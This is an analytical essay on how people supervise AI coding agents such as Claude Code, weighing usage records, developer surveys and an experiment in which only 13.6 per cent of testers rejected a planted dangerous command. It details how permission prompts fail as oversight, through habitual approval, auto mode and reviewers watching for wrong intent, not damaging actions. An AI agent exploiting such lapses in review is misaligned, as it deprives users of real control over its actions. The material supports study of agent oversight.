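Companies that run AI coding agents can record every session, including the many in which nothing goes wrong. Accident investigators usually lack such data. A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to run tools as well as write text. If a user asks why a web page loads slowly, the agent might open files, run a test, change some code, run the test again and report what it did.

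Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each user instruction led to about ten actions, and a typical session contained about four instructions. Users therefore have to decide repeatedly how much of this work to check.

### What the user approves

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Users could approve the action once, allow all similar actions, or turn the requests off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, reports that GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex also distinguish approving one action from giving permission for a session or longer. Claude Code's users can also approve or reject a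 plan before the agent carries it out, and can interrupt the agent while it works.

Turning off approval requests is a form of reliance, and interrupting the agent is a kind of takeover. An approval is ambiguous because the log looks the same whether the user studied the command or clicked without reading it.

Even a user who reads the command in an approval request may learn little from it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval requests in products on the market show only the raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes contain more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

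The same study examined 290 user reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval request did not show what would happen to the files (some cases involved both). Like accident reports, these reports cover only cases that went wrong.

### Approving less and interrupting more

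Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from an instruction until the agent stops.

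Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, in which new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures do not show that experienced users supervise as closely overall, because a user who approves actions one by one can also stop the agent by rejecting a request. If a turn includes three requests and the user has a 3 per cent chance of rejecting each, about 9 per cent of such turns will contain a rejection, in addition to any interruptions.

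Longer turns also give users more chances to interrupt. Suppose new users' turns contain five actions and experienced users' turns contain twelve. New users would then interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times, so experienced users would interrupt more often per turn but less often per action.

Many interruptions are also weak evidence about trust. In about a third, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 per cent, users had received enough help to continue on their own. Anthropic's own model sorted the interruptions into these groups, so the percentages are approximate.

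A more serious difficulty is that users who stay long-term may differ from those who leave. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always approve everything automatically and 800 never do. If 60 per cent of the first group but only 20 per cent of the second continue to 750 sessions, 280 users will remain, 120 of them automatic approvers. The share of automatic approvers will have risen from 20 to 43 per cent without anyone changing their behaviour.

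The users with 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results 152 days later, so reaching 750 sessions took about five sessions a day. They may have had more to gain from skipping approvals from the start. To find out whether individuals changed, one would have to check what the people who reached 750 sessions did in their first 50.

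Anthropic also found that the longest turns grew between October 2025 and January 2026. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably do not explain all of it. Growing trust is one possible reason, but users may also have attempted larger tasks, and the product was improving.

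### Expertise and how much users delegate

The 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words.

Anthropic's model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale. The model based this on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. The rating applies only to the task at hand, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she specifies exactly which accounting rules a Python script must follow and spots the case it gets wrong.

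Part of the gap between novices and experts comes from differences in their work. In a regression that controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale went with 9 per cent more actions. Four steps separate a novice from an expert, which gives:

1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41

An expert's instruction would therefore trigger about 41 per cent more actions than a novice's for comparable work. Without the adjustment, the difference is 140 per cent.

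Even the smaller figure reflects more than reliance, because the rating of the user's expertise and the number of actions come from the same transcript. An instruction with five precise requirements makes the user look more expert and gives the agent more to do.

Experts may nevertheless have good reason to delegate more. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user appeared to get what they wanted and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. By this standard, 15 per cent of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33 per cent of sessions at the intermediate level or above. With a coding agent, task skill may raise *p*, the machine's chance of success, as well as *q*, the operator's own chance, because the agent gets better instructions. A radiologist's skill, by contrast, does not improve an image classifier's suggestions.

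The evidence for this is incomplete because experts may be more likely to ask for tests and so leave more proof of success. The records also do not show what the same users could have achieved without the agent, so *q* is unknown.

On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it, so more actions per instruction do not mean that users hand over every decision. They may trust the agent to carry out a plan without trusting it to choose one.

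### Why users approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reviewing each command.

As with other kinds of advice, the raw rate of agreement can be misleading. If one command in 1,000 deserves rejection, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of requests. An approval rate of 97 per cent could therefore reflect careful review, careless review or a mixture of both.

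The contrast with plans seems more telling, because the same product presents both. However, a plan contains many steps, and an objection to any of them is a reason to reject it. If a user objects to 3 per cent of steps, whether they appear alone or in a plan, and a plan has 16 independent steps, the chance of rejecting the plan is:

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

This user would produce exactly the reported figures while examining every step equally closely. Real plans may be shorter, and objections to different steps are unlikely to be independent, but the gap alone still does not prove that people pay more attention to plans. A plan is also easier to understand than a raw command, and a user who rejects it can have it revised before the agent starts work.

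The 97 per cent also covers only the requests that users still received. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (text commands to the computer's operating system) run without approval. Of all active command-line users, 5 per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. At some point, 62 per cent of users had bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

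These settings seem to be better evidence of reliance than a single click because they affect everything the agent does afterwards. But people may choose them for reasons other than trust. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

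Effort could explain much of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that some users approve everything automatically because the alternative is answering hundreds of requests per session. At ten seconds each, reading 200 requests takes 33 minutes. A developer who doubts the agent may still decide that avoiding the occasional mistake isn't worth that much time, and so rely on a system they do not fully trust.

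### Dividing the variation between people and tasks

Usage records don't show how people saw what they did. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, mostly in the United States, who used coding agents. The developers rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53 per cent gave a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 34 per cent for planning. Yet 12 per cent supervised agents closely in testing, and 13 per cent let them work independently in planning.

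To find out whether autonomy depends more on the person or on the activity, Wu and colleagues treated each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + developer's difference + activity's difference + remainder

Suppose the overall average is 3.2, one developer usually rates 0.8 above it, and testing usually gets 0.2 more than other activities. Her expected rating for testing is 4.2. If she gives it a 3, the remainder is −1.2.

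If the parts are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to the variance of the ratings. Each part then accounts for a share of the total. The last column shows what these shares would mean if the ratings as a whole had a standard deviation of 1.2 points:

| Source of differences | Share of variance | 95% confidence interval | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|---|
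| Developers | 27.6% | 22.7% to 32.7% | 0.63 |
| Activities | 2.1% | 0.4% to 4.8% | 0.17 |
| Remainder | 70.3% | not reported | 1.01 |

The freedom given to agents therefore varied far more between developers than between activities. A company trying to predict how much freedom an agent will get would learn more from knowing who is using it than from knowing whether the job is testing or documentation.

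However, the remainder is much larger than either share. It includes measurement error and any differences in how individual developers treat particular activities. If one developer gives the agent freedom in testing but not in documentation, and another does the opposite, the two developers may have the same average, and so may the two activities. In that case, all the variation falls in the remainder, even though both developers' choices depend strongly on the activity. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 software engineers and concluded that the same programmer may want strict oversight for some files or actions and much lighter oversight for others.

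Asking the same developers to rate the same activities again a few weeks later would help to separate stable preferences, which would appear in the remainder both times, from error or changes in circumstances.

The 27.6 per cent share for developers also covers more than their personalities. Some of it may come from their environment, since they work for different employers, on different projects and with different agents. Some developers may also tend to choose high or low numbers on any scale. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agents' design may contribute too, because many agents set permissions for a whole session or project. A developer who wants to supervise planning more closely than testing may find it too much trouble to keep changing the settings.

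The small share for activities depends on which activities the survey compared. "Testing" can mean checking a colour on a web page or running a script against a live customer database. If Wu and colleagues had asked about tasks this specific, the differences between tasks would probably have been larger.

### What developers at Microsoft would accept

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI involved. Three language models sorted the answers into five levels of autonomy by majority vote, and two researchers checked a sample. In 74 per cent of the answers, developers wanted AI at most to produce work that would take effect only after they approved it. In the other 26 per cent, they would let it proceed without requiring their approval.

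The kind of task mattered more visibly in this survey. If a developer has a 50 per cent chance of accepting at least a given level of autonomy for development work such as coding, the estimates imply a chance of about 63 per cent for testing and other quality work, 30 per cent for design and planning, and 25 per cent for a group of tasks that includes mentoring and communication. This last group may explain part of the difference from Wu and colleagues' result, because developers may feel very differently about mentoring a colleague than about writing code. Choudhuri and colleagues also asked what people wanted over the next one to three years, so current permission settings limited the answers less.

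Developers with more AI experience and a greater tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy. Years of software engineering experience made no significant difference. Everything the survey measured about the developers and their tasks explained only 7 per cent of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding how much autonomy each developer generally accepted raised this to 49 per cent, so about 42 per cent of the variation came from consistent differences between developers that the survey's measures did not explain.

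This figure may be too high. The researchers divided each written answer into separate tasks, so a developer who wrote that AI could produce code, tests and documentation with approval would have received the same level for all three. The three levels would look like independent signs of a consistent attitude, even though they came from one answer.

The survey did not measure trust, so it cannot show how much of the unexplained difference is due to trust. Some of the results suggest reasons other than trust. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, and those who found a task more demanding were more willing to let AI make the decisions. A developer could therefore let an agent make more decisions during a difficult week without trusting it more.

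### Checking the code but not the commands

A developer can check the code an agent writes, the actions it takes while writing it, or both. Code review can miss the effects of an action, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

Wu and colleagues asked developers how they reviewed an agent's code and how they reviewed its actions before approving them. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant, but groups of about 100 people may be too small to detect a moderate one.

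The 61 per cent may be less alarming than it sounds, because a developer who often lets an agent search the web without close review counts the same as one who lets it delete files. Of all 203 developers, 36 per cent often approved access to the internet or connected tools without close review, and 21 per cent often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review. Approving a familiar, harmless action quickly can also be sensible.

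Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without close review. Diffs may give people something specific to check, or people who like to check details may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because people who use agents more may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

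The developers' reasons for intervening resemble those in Anthropic's records. In the survey, 65 per cent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to watch mainly for work they did not want. This kind of supervision might miss an agent that understands the task but does damage while carrying it out.

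### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Neither usage records nor surveys show whether people would notice a dangerous command. Before it changed Claude Code's default settings, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. In each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.

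Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points. The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

A permission request is much like an alarm that sounds before both safe and dangerous actions, so nearly all its warnings are false. The low catch rate resembles the effect of frequent false alarms on the drone pilots, and its fall over the session would be expected if people gradually stopped reading the requests.

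The catch rate could also have fallen without any decline in attention. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, so they may be more likely to reach the fiftieth. If the position of the dangerous command depended on how far testers got, the late group would contain more fast clickers, which would lower its catch rate. Choosing the position at random before each session, and comparing only testers who reached the later position, would rule this out.

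The rate at which the testers rejected safe commands also matters, because someone who rejected 13.6 per cent of all requests at random would catch 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of requests in general. If the testers rejected safe requests at that rate, their *d*′ would be about 0.8. They could then tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but slightly less well than the inspectors in the hard version of Douer and Meyer's task could tell faulty items from intact ones.

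The testers also had little reason to be careful. They were not working on their own projects, and a mistake would not hurt them, so the harm *L* in the rule for sensible reliance was close to zero. Some may have assumed, correctly, that a command could do no real damage in a test environment. Developers with their own files at risk might catch more.

On the other hand, the testers received a clearly dangerous command in a separate request, and they knew that someone was assessing their work. A developer might face a subtler command late at night, or have turned the requests off. The 13.6 per cent figure is strong evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in permission requests, but a poor estimate of how often developers miss them in their own work.

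In Wu and colleagues' survey, about 36 per cent of respondents reported no type of action that they often approved without close review. If the testers in the experiment were similar, some people who think they review requests closely would have approved the dangerous command. The experimenters could have tested this by asking the testers afterwards how carefully they had read the requests.

### How default settings change reliance

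A default setting is part of the environment, because it affects every user who does not change it. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. In this mode, software reviews the agent's actions and the user receives far fewer approval requests. Users who had set a different default kept it. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on these plans.

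Changing the default can greatly alter the usage records without any change in trust. Suppose that, regardless of the default, 25 per cent of users choose automatic approval and 15 per cent choose manual approval, while the other 60 per cent leave the setting alone. With manual approval as the default, 25 per cent of users approve automatically. If the default becomes automatic approval, the figure rises to 85 per cent. Anyone using automatic approval to measure trust would conclude that trust had more than tripled.

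Changing a default setting is therefore better evidence of what a user wants than keeping it. The users in the February records who approved everything automatically had moved away from manual approval, so most of them had probably chosen deliberately. Those who still approved each action may have preferred to, or may never have looked at the settings. Since August, the reverse has been true, so switching back to manual approval is better evidence of a user's attitude than leaving approval automatic.

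Anthropic acknowledges that the old default may explain some of the rise in reliance with experience. New users started with manual approval, and some may have taken time to find the setting they had wanted all along. Their reliance would then have grown without any change in their trust.

The new default may also have affected the survey answers. Wu and colleagues collected them in August and September 2026 and asked about the past month or the most recent typical month. Of the respondents, 79 per cent used Claude Code, and some of these users probably had the old default for part of that time and the new one for the rest. When they reported how often they approved actions without close review, they could have meant actions they approved themselves or actions a setting approved for them.

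Choudhuri and colleagues warn that unless people decide deliberately how much to leave to AI, the default settings of their tools will change that amount with each release. The change in August offered a way to measure the influence of defaults. Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan kept manual approval for the time being, so one could compare how much automatic approval rose among them and among other users over the same weeks. The groups differ in other ways, and companies often choose settings for their staff, but growing trust would be a poor explanation for a sudden jump in only one group.

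### Checking a company's own data

Anthropic collected both the usage records and the experimental results, and it published the August findings to justify a change that gave users fewer requests to review. It therefore had an interest in showing that people review requests badly. The survey by Wu and colleagues and the small study in *Options, Not Clicks*, neither of which came from Anthropic, also found that many people approve actions without much attention. But neither measured how often people miss a dangerous command, so the 13.6 per cent figure still needs to be replicated independently.

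Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a trial that gave three outside research groups some access to the usage data. One group, METR, is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. The researchers chose the questions, Anthropic's model answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only summaries. The Claude Code sample came from individual customers who had allowed Anthropic to use their data to improve its models, so it left out corporate teams.

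The appendix also notes that when a question requires an answer for every conversation, the labeling model gives one even if the conversation contains almost no evidence. The expertise ratings could have the same problem. A senior engineer who writes a single vague line because the task is trivial may be rated a novice, and the short task then makes novices seem to delegate less.

Each study in the trial drew its own random sample, so outside researchers could not follow the same users over time to test whether experienced users had learned to approve more or the more cautious users had left. A company could answer this question, and the one about defaults, by assigning the starting setting at random when people sign up and following all of them, including those who stop using the agent. It would also have to record the harm agents did under each setting to find out which users had been right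 to rely on the agents.
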